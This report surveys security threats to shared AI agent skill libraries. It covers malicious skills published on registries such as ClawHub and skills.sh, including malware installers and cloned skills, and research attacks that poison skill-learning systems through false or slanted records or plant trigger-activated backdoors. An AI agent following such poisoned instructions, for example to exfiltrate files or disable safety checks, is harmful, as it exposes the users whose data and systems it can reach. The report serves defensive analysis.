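# Containing Poisoned and Unsafe Skills in Shared Agent Skill Libraries

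## Shared skill libraries, their contributors and the basics of federated learning

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads to do a kind of task so that it doesn't have to work out the procedure again each time. A skill library is the set of skills that one or more agents can retrieve, and a registry is a public or company-wide site where people publish, find and install skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five registries, the smallest with more than 40,000 skills and the largest with more than 700,000.

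Sharing skills saves a lot of repeated work, but it also lets a stranger's malicious or faulty skill reach an agent with access to someone's files and passwords. Federated learning has a similar problem, because many participants train one model together and any of them may send something harmful. Researchers have spent years developing defences against this. How far those defences apply to skills depends on what a skill is and how it gets into the library.

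### What a skill contains

In the most widely used format, a skill is a folder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format and made it an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, named SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in any form. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

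In the short note *Agent Skills*, Willison (2025) called the standard "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. For example, the author's name and the version number go into an optional free-text field, where anyone can type anything. The standard's validation tool checks the header and the naming rules, but does not test what the instructions would make an agent do.

skills.sh's *xlsx* (2026) illustrates these parts. It is a skill for creating, editing and analysing Excel workbooks, with about 212,800 installs from a public registry. Its instructions recommend particular Python libraries and set formatting conventions for financial models (blue for inputs, black for formulas). The skill also recalculates every formula through the free office suite LibreOffice and scans for errors such as division by zero. Nous Research publishes a similar skill with named helper scripts that recalculate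 formulas and insert or delete rows without breaking the references between cells. All of this is harmless, but the registry attaches a notice to *xlsx* because it contains shell commands, which may run directly on the user's system.

Anthropic's documentation page *Agent Skills* describes how an agent loads and uses a skill. At startup, the model sees only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a user asks the agent to add quarterly totals to a budget file, the model matches the request to the description of the spreadsheet skill and reads that skill's whole SKILL.md file. If the instructions refer to another document, the agent opens it when needed. If they call for a script, the agent runs it and sees only the output. The code never enters the context window, the text that the model can see, so an agent can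 run a recalculation script without reading it.

A skill can therefore contain harmful content in its description, which the agent uses to choose skills, in its instructions, which steer the model, or in its scripts, which act on the computer. A check on one of these parts may miss harm in the other two. The damage also depends on where the skill runs. According to Anthropic, skills that run through its programming interface have no network access, while skills in Claude Code, its coding agent, have the same network access as any other program on the user's machine. A script that tried to send the budget file elsewhere would fail when run through the programming interface but might well succeed in Claude Code.

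Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent skills, gave a formal definition that fits other formats too. A skill is a tuple

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

where *C* is the condition under which the skill applies, *π* the policy that picks the next action, *T* the condition for stopping and *R* the interface through which an agent calls it. For the spreadsheet skill, *C* is roughly "the task involves a workbook", *π* is the instructions together with the scripts, and *T* might be a recalculated workbook with no errors in it. The definition separates skills from some close relatives. A tool performs one fixed operation, such as writing a file, and a plan normally lasts for a single session. A memory records what happened, whereas a skill records how to act.

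### Four routes into the pool

The simplest way to contribute a skill is to write the folder and publish it in a registry, where others can install it. *EvoSkill* (2026) described skills as still mostly hand-written that spring. The publisher controls all the text and code, and can replace them later. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, pointed out that a new version keeps the trust that earlier versions earned, and that agents may start using it without human review.

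Contributors can also feed a library without writing any skill. Their agents record trajectories, which contain the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool outputs and the outcome. Somebody else's language model, called an evolver, looks for patterns across these records and writes or revises the shared skills. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that sends accepted updates to every connected agent. If dozens of sessions went wrong because an agent saved a workbook before recalculating it, the evolver might add a rule to recalculate first. Turning observed behaviour into a shared instruction in this way is called promotion.

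Trajectories tend to contain private material, such as the figures in the budget file. Some designs therefore keep them on the contributor's side and send only a skill patch, a structured edit that adds, changes or deletes part of a skill. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *FedSkillGit* (2026) take this approach, and the clients in *P-FedSkill* (2026) attach counts of how often each procedure succeeded and failed. Because the trajectories stay with the contributor, a server that receives "recalculate first: 40 successes, 2 failures" has no record to check the claim against.

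Finally, an agent can write and store skills itself. The idea goes back at least to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Voyager set itself a task, wrote a program for it, ran the program and used any errors to revise it. A separate instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager stored the program in its library, indexed by an embedding of the program's description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If the task was still incomplete after four rounds, Voyager moved on to another one. For each new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs from the library.

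Skills that one agent stores this way can help a different agent. Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, an unrelated agent, and tested it on four new tasks, with three attempts at each. AutoGPT failed every attempt without the library, but with it made a compass in two of three attempts, and a diamond pickaxe and a golden sword in one each. A flaw in a stored program would presumably pass to other agents in the same way, and Voyager checked only whether the program had achieved its task. That may be enough in a game, but the same check on a spreadsheet skill would not detect that the agent had overwritten the only copy of the file.

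Self-written skills are not always an improvement either. Jiang and colleagues reported results from SkillsBench, a benchmark from early 2026, in which human-curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Models have improved since, and developers clearly want agents to write useful skills. In *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), Anthropic hoped that agents would come to create, edit and evaluate their own skills.

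### Who can do harm

A malicious publisher uploads a skill that is harmful from the start. Jiang and colleagues described a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into one marketplace. A compromised publisher is a legitimate maintainer whose account an attacker has taken over. Taking over an account can serve the attacker better than publishing a new skill, because a spreadsheet skill with 200,000 installs, for example, already has users who trust it.

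Sybil contributors are false identities that one party runs. Badhe and Tiwari noted that an attacker can publish many near-identical variants of one malicious skill in a registry so that agents' searches return it more often. Where an evolver learns from trajectories, false identities could make one party's account look like the independent experience of many users.

The last source of harm is an honest agent that has learned a bad habit without any attacker's involvement. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that change through their own experience. In one example, a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with happy customers begins to offer refunds that nobody has asked for. In the paper's tests, agents built on leading models of the time also wrote and reused tools with potential security holes in more than 76% of cases.

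A poisoned skill contains harmful behaviour that an attacker caused, either by adding it directly or by planting false evidence. An unsafe skill leads to harm that nobody intended. For example, a spreadsheet skill is poisoned if an attacker has made its recalculation script secretly copy the workbook to an outsider. It is unsafe if it deletes any row with an error because doing so reliably produced error-free workbooks in the past.

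The distinction between poisoned and unsafe skills does not depend on whether the contributor is honest. Shao and colleagues also considered an agent that takes useful-looking code containing a backdoor from a public repository and turns it into a tool. If the agent then shares that tool, an honest contributor has passed on a poisoned skill. Banning the agent would remove a reliable contributor without stopping the attacker. In the case of the deleted rows, no one acted maliciously, so a defence that looks for malicious contributors would not help.

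### Federated learning and its defences

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google with mobile phones in mind. What people type and photograph is good training data, and too private to collect. So the data stay on the phones and the model travels. One round of training goes like this:

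1. A central server picks some of the participants, known as clients, at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own data.
3. Each client sends back the changed model, or just the changes.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the next round starts from the result.

Clients with more data count for more in the average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

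Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) that client *k* returns in round *t*, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client *k* holds, and *n* is the total number of examples across the participating clients.

Averaging two neural networks generally does not produce a useful one. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it outperformed both of them on the full training set. This is why the server starts every round by sending out one common model.

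The paper explicitly set aside clients that send corrupted updates, and plain averaging has no protection against them. For example, three clients with 500, 400 and 100 examples have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the two larger clients honestly return 2 and 3 for a single parameter, they contribute 2.2 to the average. The smallest client can then make the average −5 by sending −72. A small weight doesn't prevent the attack, and a client can also lie about how much data it has to get a larger one. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) listed an attack of this kind in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, in which a participant trains on little data and claims to have a lot. A client that may send anything, through fault or malice, is called a Byzantine client. *GuardFed* (2025) restated a finding from earlier work that no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine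 client.

*FLAegis* (2025) distinguishes two main kinds of attack on federated learning: data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a client learns from, and model poisoning, which alters the parameters before the server combines them. In a skill library, planting false trajectories for an evolver roughly resembles data poisoning, and uploading a harmful skill or patch roughly resembles model poisoning.

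The defences fall into three broad families. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a minority of bad contributions cannot move far. The simplest such rule is the median, which gives 2 in the example and would still give 2 if the attacker sent minus a million. Raj P V and colleagues warned that such rules may discard useful updates when clients' data differ widely, and that attackers with only partial knowledge of the system have got past several of them.

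Anomaly detection looks for contributions that differ from the rest and removes them before the server combines the others. *FLAegis* runs this step before robust aggregation because aggregation rules perform poorly when many clients are Byzantine. It keeps the robust rule for attackers that detection misses.

Contribution auditing examines what an individual contribution does and where it came from. For example, the server may test each update on its own small clean dataset before accepting it. Auditing is hard to reconcile with the privacy that motivated federated learning. McMahan and colleagues considered it an advantage that the server does not need to know who sent an update or keep it afterwards. Later systems went further and encrypted individual updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) observed that this leaves the server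 less to inspect.

All three families of defences were designed for lists of numbers that start from a common model. A skill is text and code, and its effect depends on the agent that loads it. Two ways of repairing a workbook have no median, and a skill that looks unusual may simply be for an unusual task. A test on clean workbooks could miss a script that misbehaves only on payroll files. It is therefore unclear which of these defences still work when the shared object is a skill.

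## How malicious skills spread through public registries

Attackers began publishing malicious skills in public registries in large numbers in early 2026. Most of the well-documented attacks took place on ClawHub and skills.sh. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that many people connect to their email, messages and files. The cloud company Vercel owns skills.sh. A malicious skill does no damage until somebody's agent installs and follows it, so attackers put much of their effort into getting their skills found and trusted.

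### Publishing in bulk

Publishing a malicious skill requires no software exploit and little programming. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 157 malicious skills and found 84% of the vulnerabilities in the written instructions in SKILL.md and less than 9% in executable code. The paper likened the effort required to that of writing a phishing email. The two registries in the study, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, collect skills automatically from public code repositories and do not vet them centrally.

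Because publishing a skill takes so little effort, attackers publish them in bulk. Snyk (2026), a security company, saw daily submissions of new skills rise from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, counted 28 malicious skills published between January 27 and 29, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. All of them used the same control server. In February, VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, traced 314 skills to a single ClawHub account that used them to deliver malware. On the registries that Liu and colleagues studied, one actor was behind 85 of the 157 malicious skills. These 85 each imitated a different brand but shared the same 26 lines of text.

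Koi (2026), another security company, named the main ClawHub campaign ClawHavoc. The skills had professional-looking documentation that listed an extra program to install before first use. On Apple computers, the program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Installing a required program is a normal part of setting up software, so neither a person nor an agent has much reason to be suspicious. Two skills outside the campaign had working code for searching a prediction market, and running a search opened a backdoor while still returning results, so anyone who tested them would have seen them work.

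### Getting noticed

Users can't read thousands of skills before choosing one, so they go by names and popularity, both of which attackers can fake. According to ClawSouls' *The ClawHub Malware Incident*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly created a test skill with a backdoor and used bots to push its download count past 4,000, which made it the most downloaded skill on ClawHub. A falsely high ranking presumably attracts real users, whose downloads then maintain it.

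Real attacks reached popular skills too. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reported that a very popular ClawHub skill called "Twitter" listed a required add-on that downloaded password-stealing software.

Imitation lets an attacker exploit someone else's reputation. In ClawHavoc, Koi found 29 skills whose names were misspellings or variants of "clawhub", the name of the marketplace's own command-line tool. It also found 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities, many of which shared a name and differed only in a random suffix. Badhe and Tiwari warned about this kind of flooding with near-identical variants. Removing one copy does little to stop it. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake of the ClawHub tool that disappeared from the site on February 3, while a variant under a slightly different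 name was still available and had nearly 100 installs.

A malicious skill can be a nearly exact copy of a legitimate one. Liu and colleagues found a clone of a presentation-making skill in which the attacker had added three lines to a 484-line file. The new lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which silently uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The rest of the skill worked as before.

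### Changes after the review

In response to the February campaigns, ClawHub began scanning published skills with VirusTotal. Some attackers then moved the malware out of the skills. OpenSourceMalware described ClawHub skills that sent users to a polished website for a supposed OpenClaw tool, and the website served the malware. A scan of the skill's files would not cover that website.

Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub and found five malicious skills that the new screening had not blocked. One of them advised users on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from an outside website, with links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could edit the list at any time to change the advice every installed copy gave, without updating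 the skill.

Automatic updates have a similar effect on installed skills, and *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) advises users to turn these updates off. Pinning a skill to one reviewed version should also help. However, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that let four major coding agents run code without checking it against the pinned version. Some attackers in the first ClawHub wave published fake updaters. According to Unit 42, these scheduled a recurring job on the user's machine that kept the attacker's connection alive after the user deleted the skill.

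Outside content is a risk even when a skill's publisher is honest. A skill may link to a website whose owner later gives up the address, and anyone who then registers that address can control what the skill's users receive. The security firm AIR found 925 live skills with dead links of this kind. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR registered the addresses and gained control of about 134,000 agents, though Sequoia has invested in AIR and is not an independent source. SiliconANGLE reported that AIR also found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million total installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of those sources may be harmless today, but their content can change after an add-on is reviewed.

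### The AIR test skill

In June 2026, AIR described an experiment with its own skill, brand-landingpage, which offered to build a brand's web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The Hacker News (2026) covered the experiment in detail. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, later compared AIR's description with the traces on GitHub.

AIR first submitted the skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it then appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to inspect a skill's files.

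The skill's files contained no malicious code. They sent the agent to a documentation page for installing the Stitch software, at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe. Hoppe pointed out that nearly all of the skill's instructions would be good practice in an honest skill for new software. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer who didn't know Google's real one couldn't have noticed.

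Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. An attacker could have used the same method to read files or enter company systems that each agent could access.

AIR reported that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted the email addresses it received, so the figure should represent agents that ran its code, which is much stronger evidence than a download count. But nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure, and The Hacker News noted that the firm was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. Hoppe examined traces including the submission, the maintainers' review and the skill file, which was still online in September 2026. These traces support AIR's account of how the skill got in, but cannot show how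 many agents ran the script.

### The cloned Paperclip skills

Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack that followed much the same course a few weeks later. On July 2, 2026, someone using the name Karli registered a web address and a GitHub organisation that closely resembled those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Karli then copied Paperclip's entire public source code, including its skills. By July 5 the copied skills were on skills.sh, where one already showed 2,264 installs. Its text was still identical to the original. Zenity did not explain how a three-day-old copy had gained so many installs, some of which may not have been genuine.

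The skills became malicious on July 11, when Karli added a setup guide in seven places. The guide presented a download from Karli's server as part of the official installation. The downloaded program searched more than 100 locations where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent what it found to Karli. An agent would open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so the main skill files still looked legitimate. Several other skills in the family contained no harmful command but referred agents to the skill that had the guide. The same day, the family ranked eighth on the site's 24-hour trending list, with 46,600 installs across six skills.

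Karli also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Defenders spotted one in less than two hours and the other in less than one. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious, until Zenity noticed them on August 1 while running a large batch of skills in a test environment. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but this did not delete the copies on users' machines. The difference suggests that skill registries were monitored much less effectively than PyPI at the time, although two packages and one family of skills are a small sample.

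By August 2 the family's install counters added up to more than 1.7 million. The number of compromised machines is unknown and probably far smaller:

- The total adds up the counters of many skills from the same repository. Several of them showed nearly 300,000 each, so one user who installed the whole family may have counted several times.
- Some installs took place before July 11, when the skills were still clean. Those users were at risk only if they later received the altered version.
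- Having the altered version was not enough. The agent also had to run the malicious program, either by following the setup guide or through one of the other triggers that Karli had placed in the copied software.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, advised treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program had run, and treating any other installation as an exposure to investigate. It advised users to replace their passwords and keys if they could not rule out that the program had run. Some press coverage was less careful. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described the installs as "1.7 million downloads" next to the word "victims", though the article explained that they were not unique users. The article also reported that Zenity had found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package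 names that attackers had apparently reserved for later.

### How common malicious skills are

Estimates of the share of malicious skills in the main studies range from about 0.2% to 12%. The highest comes from Koi, which audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026 with help from an OpenClaw agent and had a human researcher check every finding. Two other studies found about 2%. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, judged ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks in language-model applications. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a Snyk study (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), looked for malicious payloads in skills from several marketplaces. The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET (2026), which scanned skills from popular repositories between March and May.

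| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16, 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 ("likely") | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET, May 2026 | almost 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

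A single campaign explains most of the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. ClawHavoc accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit. Without them, 6 of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%, which is close to the rate Liu and colleagues found on other registries. Their rate would also fall, to 0.07%, without one actor's 85 skills. When so few publishers produce so many of the malicious skills, the malicious share at any moment mostly reflects whether one of them has recently been active.

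The collection date therefore matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, and the larger ClawHub wave began on the last day of that month. Unit 42 reported that Bitdefender, another security company, found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it examined from the first weeks after the platform's release. *ClawdPwned* covered about as many ClawHub skills as Koi's first audit but found only a seventh as many malicious ones. Hundreds of malicious skills arrived within three days, so a small difference in timing could account for much of the gap.

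The studies also differ in what they count. In the Beurer-Kellner sample, 13.4% of skills had at least one critical security issue, but only 1.9% had a confirmed malicious payload. The larger figure includes skills that are dangerous because of careless design rather than malice. Liu and colleagues first searched the text and code of their sample for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 skills. They ran each of these for up to 60 seconds per execution in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented website. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

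This procedure is strict enough to miss some cases. The researchers re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93% contained dormant triggers, which had not fired during the test. They therefore call 157 a lower bound. Counting all the dormant cases as attacks would be a mistake, though, because the test did not show what the untriggered code would do.

The studies define "malicious" differently. Liu and colleagues treated tools for authorised security testing as legitimate, but ESET classified a group of skills for attacking computer networks as malicious because unskilled criminals could easily misuse them. *ClawdPwned* included a skill for manipulating Reddit votes with multiple accounts, which harms other people but may do exactly what its user wants. Koi, Snyk and ESET sell protection against malicious skills, which gives them a commercial reason to define the problem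 broadly.

In the newest counts, the number of malicious skills ESET had found rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in three months. The number of skills it had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%. In October 2026, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) drew on 35,878 submitted skills. Such submissions are useful for studying attackers' methods, but they are not a random sample of any registry.

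The percentage of skills that are malicious is also a poor guide to a user's risk, because installs are unevenly distributed. The six Paperclip clones on the trending list would barely change the rate in a survey of 900,000 skills, yet they were among the first skills a visitor to skills.sh would have seen that day. Weighting the rate by installs would come closer to measuring how often agents load a malicious skill, but none of the studies in the table did this.

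## How false or unsafe experience becomes a shared skill

The attackers on ClawHub and skills.sh had to publish a skill themselves. When an evolver writes the skills, an attacker can instead supply records of agents at work that lead it to write a harmful one. Honest users can cause the same result by accident. Two systems from Alibaba, SkillClaw and Trace2Skill, are the best examples because researchers have described both in detail and then attacked them.

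### From trajectories to a shared skill

SkillClaw serves many users who each run their own agent. Ma and colleagues describe a daily cycle:

1. During the day, the system collects the trajectories of every agent's sessions. It also notes which skills the agent used, whether any tool returned an error and roughly how well the session went.
2. It groups the sessions by skill. All sessions that used the spreadsheet skill end up together, whoever they came from. Sessions that used no skill form their own group.
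3. The evolver reads each group and chooses one of three actions. It can refine the skill, create a new skill for a procedure that keeps recurring, or skip the group because the evidence is too weak.
4. At night, the system runs the old and new versions of the skill on tasks from that day, using the environments of users who are idle. A language model compares the results and accepts the new version only if it does better.
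5. The accepted skills go out to all agents for the next day.

The evolver reads successful and failed sessions together, using the successes to decide which parts of a skill to keep and the failures to decide which to fix. Ma and colleagues tested the system in a six-day simulation with eight users. They argue that the shared skills cannot get worse over time, because only improvements pass the nightly comparison. But the comparison measures only task success and stability, so the argument applies only to those two qualities. A spreadsheet skill that deletes every row with an error might well score higher than its predecessor on both.

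*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects all its records before it edits anything. An agent works through a set of tasks, and a benchmark marks each result right or wrong. The successes go to one language model, which reads each record once and looks for patterns worth keeping. The failures go to another, which can open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a possible fix. If it cannot explain a failure, it drops the record. Each remaining record produces one skill patch.

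Trace2Skill then merges the patches in rounds. If it merges eight at a time, for example, 30 patches become four and then one. The merging model has instructions to prefer patterns that many patches share and to discard one-off edits. Before applying the final patch, the software rejects edits to files that don't exist and checks the skill's format.

Favouring repeated lessons is sensible when the people behind the records are honest, since a single session may reflect one user's habits or a passing fault. The resulting skills can also help agents other than the one that produced the records. Ni and colleagues report that a skill learned from the runs of a smaller Qwen model raised a larger one's score on a test about tables by up to 57.65 percentage points. A harmful lesson could presumably spread between models in the same way. As described, neither system checks whether those people are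 trustworthy or whether the lesson is safe.

### Three false records

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, attacked both systems with a method they call PoisonedEvolution. Their attacker can read the shared skill, as any user can, and contribute a few records. The attacker cannot see other people's records or the evolver's instructions, and cannot edit the skill. Under these limits, a poisoned skill results only if three conditions hold together:

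$$\text{Poisoning success} = \text{Inclusion} \wedge \text{Attribution} \wedge \text{Realisation}$$

Inclusion means that the false records get past any filter and reach the evolver. Attribution means that the evolver treats the harmful behaviour as the reason a task succeeded, or its absence as the reason a task failed. Realisation means that the behaviour survives summarising and merging and appears in the finished skill. Attribution is the condition specific to this kind of attack, because an agent that looks up a false document may act on it directly, whereas an evolver must first judge the behaviour worth teaching to others.

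The experiments used a spreadsheet skill and records of an agent solving spreadsheet tasks. In each trial the evolver received 30 records, three of them from the attacker, and made one update. Chen and colleagues tested four harmful behaviours: sending out sensitive data, deleting source files, fetching software from an untrusted source and switching off safety checks. They used harmless stand-ins throughout and never executed any of the behaviours.

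SkillClaw wrote the planted behaviour into the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). Among the evolvers, GPT-5.4 did so in 70 of 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B each did so in all 100. Trace2Skill's rate was lower, at 369 of 600 trials (61.5%), probably because its separate analysis and merging stages gave the behaviour more chances to drop out.

The two systems also differed in which harms they let through. An instruction to switch off safety checks entered the skill in 146 of 150 trials on SkillClaw but only 28 of 150 on Trace2Skill. The false records on Trace2Skill were failures, so the analyst was looking for a missing step that would have made the task succeed, and switching off a check rarely looks like one. An instruction to delete source files entered the skill in 124 of 150 trials on Trace2Skill. An operator who tested that system only with the instruction to switch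 off safety checks would greatly overestimate its safety.

Attribution mattered as much as the paper's theory predicts. The behaviour reached the skill in 8 of 25 trials when it only appeared at one point in the records, and in all 25 when the records described it as the reason for the outcome.

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of false records and the size of the batch:

| False records | Total records | Share of false records | Trials with a poisoned skill |
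|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The attack succeeded in 20% of trials when one record in 30 was poisoned and in 88% when three in 100 were, although the two shares are almost the same. Repetition therefore matters much more than share. An evolver can dismiss one strange record as an accident, but three that agree look like a pattern. The other 97 records neither mention the pattern nor contradict it. Their tasks went well without it, which is weak evidence against a rule.

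This differs clearly from the plain average in federated learning, where each additional honest client dilutes a fixed number of bad updates. Here, when the batch size more than tripled, the attack succeeded in only three fewer trials out of 25. The tests used one strong evolver and stopped at 100 records, so a pool of 10,000 could behave differently. They also counted records rather than users. One user could supply all three poisoned records, so the paper proposes requiring support from several independent users.

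Chen and colleagues inspected only the text of the finished skill, so the 91% does not measure actual harm. To do damage, an agent would still have to load the skill for a suitable task, follow the harmful instruction and have the necessary permissions.

The trials also ran with two of SkillClaw's optional quality checks switched off, a judge that rates sessions and a verifier that tests a skill before publication. The verifier seems to correspond to the nightly comparison, which Ma and colleagues call a critical part of their experimental design. It is unclear whether the verifier would have stopped the attack. An agent using one poisoned skill still solved 20% of a set of ordinary spreadsheet tasks, against 18% for an agent with no skill, so the skill was still somewhat useful. However, the nightly check would compare it with the previous version of the skill, and the paper does not report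 that comparison. Testing candidates in users' own environments is also risky, because a harmful skill could do its damage during the test.

### What other attackers control

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes an attacker who gets false records into the material an agent learns from, but the targets are two other systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill. The main finding is that the learning process makes the harm harder to see. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX extracted from them.

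SkillX produced 264 skills from 65 records, about four from each, so some of this drop may come from skills that don't contain the harmful step. But misleading labels clearly contributed too. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only the content and 10% when also given the harmless-sounding name and description.

Ying and colleagues also report attack success rates of 56.2% on SkillX and 89.2% on Anything2Skill. They counted an attack as successful when the system selected a skill that the judge or a pattern search classed as a violation, and no agent carried out the harmful action. Poisoned records produced 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX test and all 30 in the Anything2Skill test. The Anything2Skill library also returned a malicious skill for 95% of ordinary tasks. Neither rate is much evidence of how often attacks would succeed in a library with a few bad skills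 among thousands of good ones.

Of 25 attack tasks, 10 triggered a violation through a skill, and 8 still did so after the researchers deleted the poisoned records. The skills sit in a separate store, so deleting a bad contributor's data does not remove what the system learned from it. All of these tests used a single model.

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restricted their attacker to true records. The attacker picks runs that succeeded with the help of a certain rule and adds notes crediting that rule, without changing the recorded actions or results. The evolver then learns the rule without the conditions that made it correct. For example, filling empty cells in a sales workbook with zeros is correct if a blank means nothing was sold, but it distorts the averages if a blank means nobody recorded the figure.

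The 95.71% success rate in the paper's abstract is the highest among six combinations of system and benchmark; the lowest is 17.86%. Repetition helped this attacker too. On the benchmark with the highest rate, success rose from 23.5% with five records to 73.5% with ten and 95.71% with fifteen. But the attacker appears to have chosen all the records the skill was learned from, so there was no competing honest evidence, unlike in PoisonedEvolution.

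*SkillPoison* also retests the two earlier attacks, with nine attempts for each attack on each of two systems. Only 3 of the 36 attempts put the complete target behaviour into a skill, and none of the 3 used PoisonedEvolution. By contrast, Chen and colleagues reported 369 successes in 600 trials on Trace2Skill, one of the systems in the retest. In the main *SkillPoison* experiment, PoisonedEvolution also reached 93.55% on one benchmark with Trace2Skill. The rates evidently depend heavily on the model, the target behaviour and how the attack is adapted, so an operator should not expect any of them to hold on a new system.

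The attacker in Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, supplies no records at all. This attacker submits tasks, 20 by default, and the victim's own agent solves them and produces genuine records of doing so. The aim is a backdoor, meaning a rule that changes the agent's behaviour only when a later task contains a certain trigger. The method, BadEvolve, learns from its own failed attempts by working out which of four stages went wrong:

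- Induction: the evolver writes the rule into a skill.
- Activation: the agent loads that skill for a task with the trigger.
- Following: the agent does what the rule tells it to do.
- Effect: this produces the result that the attacker wanted.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues tested what agents did with the finished skills. In the main tests, the agent showed the planted behaviour in an average of 79.6% of tasks with the trigger, ranging from 59.3% to 100% across twelve combinations of learning system and benchmark. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger fell by an average of only 1.1 percentage points, so ordinary performance tests would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker must know which learning system the victim uses, have access to its set of learning tasks, and place the trigger in a later task. These conditions are most realistic for open-source systems that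 learn from public tasks.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 3 of 30 records | Harmful behaviour in the written skill | 91% on SkillClaw, 61.5% on Trace2Skill |
| Ying and colleagues | Records in the learning material | Selection of a skill classed as a violation | 56.2% on SkillX, 89.2% on Anything2Skill |
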